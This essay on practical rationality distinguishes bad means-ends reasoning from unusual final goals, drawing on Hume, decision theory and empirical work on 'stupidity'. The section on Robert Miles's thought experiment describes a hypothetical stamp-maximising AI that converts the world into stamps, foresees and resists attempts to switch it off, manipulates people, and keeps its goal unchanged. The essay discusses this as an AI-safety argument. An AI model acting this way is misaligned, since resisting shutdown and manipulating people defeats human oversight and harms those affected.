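# Stupid agents and unusual goals: how to tell bad means-ends reasoning from an odd final aim

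## The claim that actions can be stupid but final goals cannot

Philosophers who study practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do, distinguish instrumental irrationality from having an unusual goal, though the two often look alike. A person is instrumentally irrational when they choose badly by the standard of their own goals and beliefs, even if what they want is ordinary. Someone with an unusual goal may pursue it perfectly well.

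A man walks out of his front door into deep snow without a coat. He may have looked at the white garden and concluded that it was a warm day for sunbathing. In that case he wants what most people want but has chosen a bad way to get it. Or he may want to cool down fast after a sauna, in which case leaving the coat behind is quite sensible. A neighbour at the window sees the same thing either way. But if she calls out that it is freezing, the sunbather will go back for his coat, while the man from the sauna will carry on because he already knew that.

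The example comes from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He uses it to argue that an agent's beliefs and actions can be stupid, but the things it wants for their own sake cannot be.

### Beliefs, goals and choices

The claim depends on a simple picture of how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that acts to get what it wants, chooses what to do. The agent has beliefs about how the world is, including what would happen if it took different actions. It also has goals, which are the things it wants. The agent chooses by means-ends reasoning, using its beliefs to work out which actions will serve its goals.

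An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal, which may itself be instrumental. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone wants chocolate, so they want to drive to the supermarket, and so they put their car keys in their pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they take the keys out again, because having them no longer helps. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Writers on AI often call it a terminal goal, and older philosophers called it an ultimate end.

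Every such chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thought it absurd to demand one. If we wanted each thing only for the sake of the next, the series would never end, and there would be no first desire to give rise to the others.

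A final goal need not override everything else. Someone who wants to save his sister's life for its own sake would still hold back if saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, because he has other final goals that would outweigh this one.

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent's sister has pneumonia. The agent assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. Her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility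 of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

The table's first row shows those figures. The second row swaps the probabilities, as if the brother believed penicillin made pneumonia worse. The third restores the true probabilities and swaps the utilities.

| The brother | Believed chance she lives, with / without penicillin | Utility of her living / dying | Expected utility of giving / withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
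| Ordinary goal, sound belief | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.3 | Gives it |
| Ordinary goal, false belief | 0.3 / 0.9 | 1 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.9 | Withholds it |
| Unusual goal, sound belief | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.7 | Withholds it |

A devoted brother with a false medical belief does the same thing as a murderous brother with a true one. Reading a good medical textbook would change the devoted brother's mind but make the murderous brother more confident.

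The table also shows why final goals might seem to be beyond criticism. The probabilities for penicillin can be wrong, and so can the multiplication, but the utilities go in at the start and no later step checks them. Decision theorists designed the model this way, so the lack of a check within it does not prove that no check exists.

### Miles's argument

Miles approached the argument through a thought experiment in Computerphile's short YouTube video *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015). He described an extremely powerful artificial agent whose only final goal is to collect stamps. The machine predicts how many stamps would result from sending different combinations of data over the internet, then sends the one it predicts will produce the most. It is so good at this that it eventually turns the whole world into stamps.

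Some viewers replied that such a machine would be an idiot. Anything truly intelligent, they thought, would notice that stamps are not that important. Miles's answer, with its steps laid out, goes like this:

1. A belief is stupid when it ignores the evidence or fails to match reality.
2. An action is stupid only relative to a goal of the agent who takes it.
3. An instrumental goal is stupid only relative to the further goal that it is there to serve.
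4. A final goal serves no further goal.
5. Only a further goal could show that a goal is stupid.
6. So no final goal is stupid.

The man in the snow illustrates the first two steps. Believing the day is warm when he can see a snowman is stupid, whatever he wants. Whether going out without a coat is stupid depends on whether he wants to keep warm or cool off, so we can't judge the action from its consequences alone.

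Miles illustrates instrumental goals with a journey. Someone who wants to visit a distant town may sensibly want to find a train station. Wanting to find a pogo stick instead would be stupid, because a pogo stick is a poor way to travel far. But if his final goal is to have fun, finding a pogo stick may be a good idea.

Step 4 only restates the definition of a final goal. Step 5 is a real assumption, and Miles says little about it beyond remarking that there is nothing to judge final goals against.

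Miles spends longer explaining why the conclusion sounds wrong. Most people feel that a mind devoted entirely to stamps is stupid. He points out that people ordinarily call actions stupid without mentioning a goal, which works because the people they are talking about mostly want similar things. This shorthand fails for the stamp-collecting machine. An observer implicitly treats collecting stamps as a means to the things humans want, sees that it is a hopeless one, and concludes that the goal itself is stupid. But the machine doesn't collect stamps for the sake of those things. Nearly all human pursuits would also be stupid if judged as means to the machine's goal, since they produce so few stamps.

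This explains the impression well and probably fits many everyday cases, such as the contempt people feel for other people's hobbies. But it does not show that the impression is wrong. People could reason this carelessly and still be right that stamps are a stupid thing to live for, if an all-consuming interest in stamps fails to meet some standard other than their own goals.

A viewer might also complain that Miles wins by definition. By intelligence he means effectiveness in pursuing goals, which rests on understanding how the world works and predicting what actions will do. Someone who builds wise aims into the meaning of the word will refuse to call the stamp collector intelligent. Miles is happy to let them. A machine that foresees every attempt to switch it off is just as dangerous under another name. (His larger purpose was to show that high intelligence can go with almost any final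 goal, which is a separate claim about what kinds of agent are possible.)

We also shouldn't expect the machine to reason itself out of wanting stamps. Miles compares changing your own final goals to taking a pill that would make you want to murder your children. If you love your children now, you have every reason to refuse it, however content it would leave you. He argues that, with a few odd exceptions, if an agent has good reason to drop a goal, that goal was instrumental all along.

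Saying that the stamp collector's final goal is not stupid does not make its conduct good, and we can still call the goal cruel. The machine may understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding only to manipulate people for stamps.

### Hume's version and its exception

The classic statement of the idea comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, published nearly three centuries ago. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he claimed that a man would not be going against reason if he preferred "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." He said the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger slight unease, and of preferring what one admits is the lesser of two goods.

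Hume thought that reason only discovers what is true or false. In his view, a belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, his word for the desires and emotions that move people to act, doesn't represent anything. A man's anger no more represents something else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Hume concluded that a passion cannot be false, and so reason has no grounds to condemn it.

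Hume allowed something close to an exception. People may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on believing in something that does not exist, as with a fear of ghosts, or when the person acts on it by means that will not achieve the end. For example, a man may long for a certain fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stop longing for it once he is convinced that it tastes foul. Hume insisted that even here, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the man's judgment about the fruit and not in his desire.

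With that last refinement, Hume goes further than Miles. If only judgments can be unreasonable, then actions cannot be, and step 2 of Miles's argument is in doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some scholars read Hume as holding that reason requires people to take the known means to their ends, while others read him as denying that reason places any requirements on action.

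The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes a case from the philosopher John Broome that is awkward for the stricter reading. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames consume him. He has no false belief, so his action isn't stupid on the stricter reading, even though he is a very clear example of instrumental irrationality. On Miles's version, the singing is stupid because it works against the man's own goal of staying alive.

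The Humean view, as philosophers now use the term, is that no goal or preference is irrational by itself. It accepts Hume's claim about the scratched finger, but a person can hold it without sharing his doubts about whether actions can be irrational.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Miles backs up the argument with another idea of Hume's. Some statements are about how things are, and others are about how things ought to be. Nobody can validly deduce an "ought" statement from "is" statements alone.

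Suppose someone says that a man ought to put on a coat because it is snowing. They might explain that snow means cold, and that he may freeze to death without a coat. Each reason adds another fact, but no number of facts can show that he ought to put on the coat without a premise such as "he ought to stay alive".

Pigden argues in *Hume on Is and Ought* that the gap between "is" and "ought" is a modest point about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing of substance that was not in the premises, and this is as true of "ought" as of any other word. The gap does not show that ethics lacks an objective basis, or even rule out defining moral words in terms of facts. For example, no rule of logic leads from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife", but the inference is safe because of what "bachelor" means. Pigden notes that Hume himself defined virtue by what people approve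 of when they are well informed and unbiased.

So the gap supports the argument about stupidity less than it may seem to. It shows that an action's consequences alone cannot make it stupid and that an observer must bring in some standard, but it does not show where that standard comes from. The premise "People ought not to throw their lives away" would complete the coat argument without referring to what the man in the snow wants.

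Miles treats goals as "ought" statements, but it is a fact about the machine that it wants stamps. Even if sending a certain message would bring in a million more, it does not follow by logic alone that the machine ought to send it. An observer needs a principle like "take the means to your ends" to call the machine stupid for failing to do so.

This principle cannot be just another of the agent's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with a puzzle adapted from Lewis Carroll. Suppose someone never applies means-ends reasoning to his goals. Giving him the extra goal of reasoning well about means would not help, because he would not apply means-ends reasoning to that goal either. Miles's argument therefore relies on one standard that is not a goal of the agent's, which makes it harder to take for granted that there are no others.

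### Two premises that need testing

Step 5, that only another goal could count against a goal, is one of the two assumptions that need testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. On a desire-based theory, what people ought to do depends on what they most want, so the madman ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, it depends on what is worth wanting, so presumably he ought not to. Anyone who accepts a value-based theory can object that a goal isn't worth wanting without appealing to another goal, and will therefore reject step 5.

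The other assumption, which is not among the six steps, is that observers can find out what an agent's final goal is. Miles's conclusion could be true without this assumption, but nobody could then use it to tell a stupid agent from one with an unusual goal. In his examples, Miles tells the reader whether the man wants to sunbathe or to cool off, but the neighbour at the window does not have that information.

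Asking the man is an obvious remedy, but an imperfect one. Hume's exerciser could instead say that he wants his health because he needs it for his work, and that he works for money, which buys pleasure. His exercise would look the same under either explanation. People can also be wrong about themselves. Someone who wants to ban guns may say that the point is to reduce crime, and only later notice that reducing crime matters to him because it would save lives. Yudkowsky doubts that people even store the whole history of how they came to value what they value, and compares the search for one's own final goals to archaeology, with plenty of room for error.

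## The ways in which the pursuit of a goal can fail

Even when an observer knows what someone wants, an action that serves that goal badly can have several explanations, and not all of them involve bad reasoning. For example, a human stamp collector has 100 pounds to spend and wants only to own as many stamps as possible. He could buy 50 stamps at a shop that charges 2 pounds each, but he goes to one that charges 4 pounds each and comes home with 25.

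### Seven explanations for one purchase

Each story in the table would explain what he did. The last one gives him a different goal.

| Explanation | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Honest false belief | A price guide that had always been reliable swapped the two shops' prices | Unlucky |
| Belief held against the evidence | He read the prices in both windows but went on insisting that the dearer shop was cheaper | Irrational belief, though his choice fits it |
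| Failure to look | He did not know which shop was cheaper and did not check | Irrational if checking was worth the cost, otherwise unlucky |
| Miscalculation | The dearer shop sold sheets of 25 for 100 pounds, the cheaper one sold strips of 5 for 10 pounds, and he got the division wrong | Irrational |
| Weakness of will | He had decided on the cheaper shop, but it was raining and the dearer one was nearer | Irrational |
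| Slip | He set out for the cheaper shop and absent-mindedly walked into the dearer one | Neither |
| Different goal | He wanted blue stamps, which only the dearer shop sold | Neither |

The collector with the faulty price guide acted sensibly on beliefs he had good grounds to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a woman wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. In one sense she has no reason to mix it with tonic, since drinking it will not give her what she wants, but her intention fits her goal and her beliefs. Similarly, we can say that the collector should have gone to the other shop, but this does not mean that he reasoned badly.

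The collector who ignores the prices in the windows irrationally believes that the more expensive shop is cheaper. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) distinguishes instrumental rationality from epistemic rationality, which is holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. The collector fails only at epistemic rationality, because going to that shop is sensible given what he believes.

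Whether he is irrational not to look depends on how much looking would cost. Suppose he knows that one shop charges 2 pounds per stamp and the other 4, but not which is which. If he picks a shop at random, his 100 pounds will buy an average of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 37.5 stamps. If a 2-pound bus ride would let him read both signs first, he would have 98 pounds left to spend at the cheaper shop, enough for 49 stamps, so he should check. But if he could only find out by taking a 30-pound taxi, he would have 70 pounds left, enough for only 35 stamps, so he should guess. If he then guesses wrong, he is unlucky rather than irrational.

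Weakness of will, or akrasia, means acting against one's own judgement about what to do. It is the clearest case of irrationality in the table, but it does not quite fit a man who wants only stamps, because he would not be tempted by a dry shop. To be tempted, he must have either an impulse that he does not regard as a good reason, or a second goal that he thinks matters less than the stamps. If he thinks that staying dry is worth 25 stamps, he has another goal and is not weak-willed.

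A slip is an odd case because the agent's goal, beliefs and intention are all in order, and he goes wrong only in carrying the intention out. He is careless, and may well call himself an idiot afterwards, but he has not decided badly.

### Instrumental incoherence

On a rough account, someone reasons badly about means when he intends an end, believes that something is a means to it, and refuses to intend that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a series of cases to show that this account is too broad.

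Someone who intends to go to Alaska may refuse to fly there, even though she believes flying would work, because she plans to go by sea. Her refusal is a failure only if she believes that flying is necessary. But that belief is not enough either. A dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend to cause pain, since the tooth will come out either way. She does need to intend to use her instruments, because she will not remove the tooth otherwise. So the agent must believe that *intending* the means is necessary. Finally, a new doctoral student knows that she will one day have to intend to submit some final paperwork, but she can leave that for later and trust herself to do it when the time comes.

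With these repairs, a person is instrumentally incoherent at a given moment if, at that moment:

1. they intend to achieve some end;
2. they believe that they will achieve it only if they now intend to take a certain means;
3. they do not now intend to take that means.

Broome's man on the windowsill of the burning hotel meets all three conditions, assuming he knows that he will not get out unless he now intends to. Of the seven stamp collectors, only the weak-willed one can meet them, and only if, as he walks into the more expensive shop, he still intends to get as many stamps as his money will buy. The collectors with the faulty guide, the stubborn belief and the bad arithmetic all think the more expensive shop will give them more stamps. The one who never looked has no belief about which shop he needs, and the absent-minded one had the right intention but failed to carry it out.

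So instrumental incoherence is a much narrower fault than bad means-ends reasoning. The collector who gets his division wrong has reasoned badly from prices he knows, so he chooses badly by the standard of his own goal and beliefs. But he is not instrumentally incoherent, because his intention fits his conclusion.

Philosophers also disagree about what someone can intend when her beliefs fall short of certainty. Suppose she believes, without being certain, that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she refuses to do. She thinks there is a tiny chance she could make it by bicycle. Some hold that she can rationally go on intending to arrive on time. Others would say that arriving on time is still her goal, but that she no longer intends it. An observer who hears her say "I'm trying to get there by nine" cannot tell whether she intends to arrive on time or only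 has it as a goal.

### Giving up the end

Suppose a tyrant intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he now intends to kill his rival. He has formed no such intention, so he is instrumentally incoherent. Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires of him:

- **Narrow scope:** If he intends to stay in power and believes that he must intend the murder to do so, then he is required to intend the murder.
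- **Wide scope:** He is required to avoid the combination of intending to stay in power, believing that he must intend the murder to do so, and not intending the murder.

On the narrow-scope reading, the requirement is to form one particular intention. If we also assume that people ought to do whatever rationality requires of them, it follows that the tyrant ought to intend a murder, which is very hard to believe. On the wide-scope reading, he can satisfy the requirement by intending the murder, by giving up his belief that it is necessary, or by giving up his intention to stay in power. Any of the three is enough, so it does not follow that he ought to intend to kill anyone.

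The weak-willed collector has the same choice at the door of the more expensive shop. He can go to the cheaper one, or he can decide he no longer cares about getting as many stamps as possible. If he really gives up that aim, the first condition no longer holds and he is no longer incoherent. His friends may be disappointed, but he isn't failing by the standard of his own goals. Someone who watches him go into the more expensive shop can't tell whether he has given up his goal or is acting against it.

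The Encyclopedia's supplement *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out several objections. One concerns a tyrant who is psychologically unable to give up either his intention to stay in power or his belief that the murder is necessary for it. He can then become coherent only by intending the murder. If people ought to take any necessary means to what they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder after all.

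One reply is to reject that principle about necessary means. The main entry describes Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and cannot do so unless he accepts the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies instead that we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern our own lives, and someone who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that respect. On his view, the tyrant therefore loses his reason to be coherent. But a tyrant who does not know that he cannot revise his end could still reflect carefully before deciding on the murder, which looks very much like self-government.

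Another objection is that the three ways out do not seem equally good. Suppose the collector makes himself coherent by deciding, on no evidence, that the cheaper shop must have closed. This seems worse than turning round or settling for fewer stamps. A defender of the wide-scope reading can answer that the collector no longer has the forbidden combination of attitudes, but now has a belief that ignores the evidence, and we can criticise him for that separately.

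### Whether there is a separate norm for means and ends

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that we need a special principle about taking the means to our ends. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz 2005) begins with two conflicting thoughts. A would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison someone just by making the killing his goal. Yet if he adopts that goal and fails to take the means to it, he seems irrational in exactly the same way as someone who fails to take the means to a worthy goal.

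Raz argues that reasons to take the means to an end come from the end's value, not from anyone's having adopted it. He imagines a woman, Annabel, who cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed her two-year-old child, so she also has a reason to buy food, even though feeding him is not one of her goals. In general, Raz thinks, if we have a reason to do something and no stronger reason against it, we have reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible.

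Raz must then explain what is wrong with the bungling murderer, who had no reason to buy poison in the first place. He argues that the murderer's ability to recognise and respond to reasons has malfunctioned. People generally believe that their goals are worth pursuing, and so believe that they have reason to take the means. If they then fail to respond to what they take to be a reason, they are irrational in a way that is common in many other parts of life, and they have not broken a rule that applies only to means and ends.

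Raz also argues that people can lack an intention to take the means without being irrational. A follow-up paper, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, gives two examples of people who are not yet irrational. One plans to visit a friend in Covent Garden in two hours but hasn't decided whether to go by bus, taxi or underground, or on foot. The other is a smoker who wants to quit and believes that the only way is to stop altogether, but is still working up the nerve to do it.

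These cases are stronger objections to a loose version of the norm than to the exact one. The visitor does not believe that he must choose a route now, and the smoker need not believe that he will fail unless he resolves to quit immediately, so neither meets the second condition. But if no one in such a position violates the norm, very few people are ever instrumentally incoherent, and the norm matters less than its prominence in philosophy suggests.

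Niko Kolodny raises a more general doubt, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about whether anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. A habit of coherence might be useful, but that does not give people a reason to follow it on every occasion. Coherence also does not reliably lead people to act as they should, since they can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude, as the tyrant would if he went ahead with the murder.

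Kolodny suggests that coherence only seems to bind us. When we tell the weak-willed collector that he is being irrational, we are pointing out that he already believes he ought to change his mind about something. The advice has force for him because of that belief, which may be mistaken.

Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing reason. Jonathan Way argues that someone who intends an end but never intends the means wastes the effort he puts into tracking his progress and watching for opportunities. Bratman appeals to self-government. Alex Worsnip argues that it is simply fitting to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when deciding what to do.

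Another reply targets Kolodny's own explanation. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss but does not yet intend to poison the office coffee, which she thinks is the only way to do it. She knows she ought to give up the plan, but she decides to poison the coffee instead. She has gone against her own judgement and done something terrible, but she now intends the means to her end. If incoherence were only a matter of going against one's own judgement, it would be hard to explain in what respect she is now more coherent.

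Sylvan writes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that most philosophers now treat Raz's worries as part of this broader debate about coherence and see no special problem about means and ends. Sylvan disagrees, partly because much reasoning that looks instrumental is not. For example, when someone knocks before entering your room out of respect for your privacy, knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in in this case, not a means of bringing respect about. An observer who misses this may see bad means-ends reasoning in someone who was not reasoning about means at all.

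This dispute matters less than one might expect for telling stupid agents from unusual ones. Raz and Kolodny both think something is wrong with the collector who gives in to the rain, but they disagree with their critics about what explains the fault. Both sides can also say that a murderer is pursuing his goal badly without implying that he has any good reason to pursue it well.

### Which acts people call stupid

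The psychologist Jonathan Baron wrote in 1985, "When we call someone stupid, we are really saying he is irrational." *What is stupid?* (Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs, 2015) quotes him and reports a first empirical study of how people use the word "stupid".

The researchers gathered 85 stories from blogs, news sites and forums in which someone called an action stupid, and 83 more from students who wrote down one such event a day. They also made altered versions of 12 stories, changing either how serious the consequences were or how responsible the person was, which brought the total to 180. Then 154 Hungarian undergraduates read the stories in sets of 15, with 26 to 31 students completing each set. For each story, the students said whether they would call the action stupid, rated how stupid it was from 1 to 10, and picked its causes from a list of 30 psychological factors such as inattention, overconfidence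 and low IQ.

The students agreed closely about which actions were stupid, scoring 0.90 where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers dropped stories that few students found stupid or whose causes they disagreed about, which left 154. A statistical analysis of the causes sorted these stories into three groups.

| Group | Share of stories | Average stupidity rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident ignorance | 49% | 8.49 | Burglars who meant to steal phones took GPS devices instead and left them on, so the police tracked them |
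| Lack of control | 18% | 8.03 | Someone cancelled a meeting with a good friend to go on playing video games |
| Absent-mindedness or lack of practicality | 33% | 7.32 | Someone pumped too much air into their car tyres |

The collector who insists on his false belief probably belongs with the confidently ignorant burglars, and the one who gives in to the rain probably belongs with the people who lack control. The collector who walks through the wrong door is absent-minded. People evidently call slips stupid even when the person's goal, beliefs and intention fit together, so Baron's remark is too simple. Instrumental incoherence could explain at most the smallest of the three groups.

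In the altered stories, whether students called an action stupid also depended on things unrelated to how well the person had reasoned. When the consequences were serious, the odds of a student calling the action stupid were 3.07 times as high as when they were negligible. The fitted figures imply that about 80 per cent of answers called the serious versions stupid, against 56 per cent for the negligible ones. Greater responsibility multiplied the odds by 1.89. Each comparison used only six stories, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other cases. A collector who trusts a reliable price guide reasons equally well whether the misprint loses him 25 stamps or his life savings, but this evidence suggests that people would be more likely to call him stupid if he lost his savings.

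Aczel and colleagues also looked at 1,878 answers in which a student declined to call the action stupid. In 91 per cent of them, the student's reason was that the person had not made a bad or wrong decision. People seem to look for a mistake, and to avoid calling an action stupid when they find none.

We cannot learn from the study how people react to an unusual goal. "The person wanted something different" was not among the 30 causes, and the students knew little about the people in the stories beyond a couple of sentences. They took the video-game player to be obsessive, compulsive or addicted. He may have been, or he may have preferred the game to his friend. Aczel told Live Science, for its article *How Stupid Can You Be?*, that calling a behaviour stupid reveals how the observer expects people to behave, and that the person doing it may have different expectations. The raters were also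 all native Hungarian speakers, mostly young women, so other people may disagree with them about which actions are stupid.

### Harm without gain

*The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity* (Cipolla, 1976), a satirical essay by the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, defines stupidity by the effects of people's actions on themselves and others, without mentioning reasoning. Intelligent people benefit both themselves and others, bandits gain while others lose, and helpless people lose while others gain. A stupid person harms others while gaining nothing, and perhaps loses as well.

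Cipolla's essay is a joke, and it has no data behind its claim that the same fraction of Nobel laureates and manual workers are stupid. But it makes a serious point that each person's gains and losses must be measured by that person's own values. If Tom hits Dick on the head and enjoys it, Tom has gained something and is a bandit. He would be stupid only if he gained nothing from it.

It follows that someone who wants to hurt people for its own sake cannot be stupid in Cipolla's sense if he succeeds without losing more than he gains. Cipolla thinks the difference between bandits and stupid people matters for self-defence, because bandits have a "nasty rationality" that their victims can predict, whereas stupid people attack with no plan and for no advantage. He also says that stupidity is the only possible explanation when someone harms us for no gain, but his own rule suggests another. If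 we do not know what Tom values, we may not recognise his gain, and so mistake a bandit with unusual tastes for a stupid person.

### Clever people who reason badly

Such mistakes may not be rare among intelligent people, so a clever person who acts strangely may not have an unusual goal. Stanovich and West report that scores on many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with measured intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Differences in intelligence would then explain roughly 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side had almost no connection with intelligence in their university samples.

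People sometimes get a problem wrong even though they have the ability to solve it. In a well-known test question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Large numbers of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got it wrong. They could all do the subtraction, but many did not stop to check the first answer that occurred to them. In *Scientific American*, Stanovich called the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence "dysrationalia".

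Later work found a closer connection. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Engle (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and estimated the abilities underlying their scores on several tests. Rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, which is strong but leaves about 70 per cent of the variance in rationality unexplained. High intelligence is therefore some evidence, though far from proof, that a strange action was not a blunder.

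Tests like the bat and ball avoid the problem of unknown goals because the experimenters can assume that people want to give the right answer. That assumption is less safe outside the laboratory. Stanovich and West count it as instrumentally irrational to give too much weight to short-term rewards at the expense of long-term well-being. But this is a failure of means-ends reasoning only if the person wants long-term well-being. Someone who cares much more about this week than about the next ten years may be making a terrible choice, but we would need some other standard to call it irrational.

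### Stupidity as a lack of concepts

In *A New Theory of Stupidity*, the philosopher Sacha Golob argues that stupidity is a more specific failing than irrationality or low intelligence. On this account, people are stupid when they undermine their own pursuit of a goal by using an unsuitable concept, because they lack a better one or grasp it only weakly. Stupidity in this sense is relative to a particular goal and concept, so the same person can be stupid about money and brilliant at physics.

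His main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front for most of the First World War. Another general supposedly remarked that Haig thought of trench warfare as "mobile operations at the halt". If that is true, and Golob does not insist that it is, Haig was trying to understand the trenches with ideas from his cavalry training. He wanted to win and worked hard, but he lacked the concepts he needed. Replacing him with a cleverer officer from the same tradition would have changed little. If he had understood trench warfare but been too lazy to think about it, he would have been negligent instead, and a more energetic general might have solved the problem.

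Golob separates stupidity from weakness of will in the same way. Both undermine a person's own goals, but a weak-willed person may have all the right concepts. By this standard, most of the seven stamp collectors are not stupid, including the one who gets his division wrong. He would be stupid in Golob's sense only if he had no concept of price per stamp and so assumed that a sheet of 25 was a better buy than a strip of 5 because it was bigger.

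Golob's verdict on the same behaviour can depend on the agent's goal. Village elders who explain every illness by witchcraft are stupid if they want fewer people to fall ill. If they want to distract the village from their own bad leadership, talk of witches may work very well. Golob also imagines politicians who publicly blame drug addicts, in a world where holding addicts responsible without blaming them would do more to reduce harm. A politician who understands this and only wants to win the next election is "poisonously cynical", in Golob's words, but not stupid. Another is stupid because he sincerely wants to help but has no concept of responsibility without blame.

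As with instrumental incoherence, people can escape the charge of stupidity by changing their goal. Golob describes two physicists in a new field for which existing concepts are badly inadequate. One is trying to grasp the phenomenon's fundamental nature, and the other wants only to make a little progress that later researchers can use. They may do much the same work, but Golob's theory implies that only the ambitious one is being stupid. This seems harsh on ambition, but Golob replies that we can admire someone for attempting more than they have the means to achieve and still think the attempt stupid, as when other players call a chess player's desperate gamble brave but stupid.

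Golob sets aside the question of whether goals themselves might be stupid, because philosophers have found it so hard to establish any standard for judging them. He also accepts that if we never knew anyone's goals, we could never tell who was stupid.

### The same purchase under two goals

Most of these verdicts would change if the collector wanted something else. One collector has no notion of price per stamp and buys the big sheet. If he wants as many stamps as possible, he is stupid by Golob's definition, and Cipolla would call him helpless, because he ends up 25 stamps short and the shopkeeper profits. If he wants blue stamps, which only that shop sells, Golob's definition no longer applies to the purchase, and Cipolla would have to call it intelligent, since both sides gain. An observer also needs to know the goal to judge whether someone is instrumentally incoherent, because the first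 condition is about what the person intends. The students in Aczel's study had to supply the goals themselves.

In *A Profession of Stupidity*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa explains that to call behaviour irrational is to say it does not fit the beliefs and desires we have ascribed to the agent, and that we may have ascribed the wrong ones. He thinks we can never rule this out when the agent is an animal that cannot tell us what it meant to do.

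Epistemic rationality is an exception, because we can criticise a belief without knowing the person's goal. If the collector has read the prices in both windows and still believes that the more expensive shop is cheaper, his belief conflicts with his evidence whatever he wants to buy. But we do need to know his goal before we criticise him for not looking at the prices, since a man who only wants blue stamps has no need to compare them. Decision theorists have tried to criticise preferences without relying on a particular goal, by asking only whether the preferences are consistent with one another.

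## Consistency as a test that ignores what the agent wants

Suppose a collector prefers blue stamps to red ones, red ones to green ones, and green ones to blue ones. We can see that his preferences are circular without knowing what he wants the stamps for. Decision theorists try to judge every agent this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as a minimal account of rationality, because it leaves out questions about which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Morris and Ripstein explain in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that the agent's ends can be anything, including helping other people or setting up fair institutions. Readers may still think the theory is about getting rich, because the usual examples are about money. Decision theorists also don't have to accept the Humean view. Thoma (2017) points out in *Advice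 for the Steady* that they can believe reason also makes demands on our ends, and leave those demands to some other theory.

### Four axioms and a theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how much follows from a few rules about preferences. The rules apply to prospects, which can be certain outcomes or lotteries with known chances of different outcomes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists four of these rules, or axioms:

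1. Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
3. Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X when we mix the same chance of some third prospect into both.
4. Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

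Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

The Encyclopedia uses three holidays to show where the numbers come from. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Someone offers you a choice between Bangkok and a lottery that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjusts the chances until you don't mind which you get. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. Giving Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 would make Bangkok 4 and describe the same preferences.

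Here the utility function only summarises the agent's preferences, whereas in the penicillin example the brother's choice followed from his utilities. The philosopher James Dreier therefore thought it misleading to advise people to maximise expected utility. Anyone who satisfies the axioms already does, and anyone who violates them has no such utility function to maximise. Better advice would be to attend to the axioms.

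Miles's stamp-collecting machine can satisfy all four. Suppose it ranks prospects by the average number of stamps they would bring:

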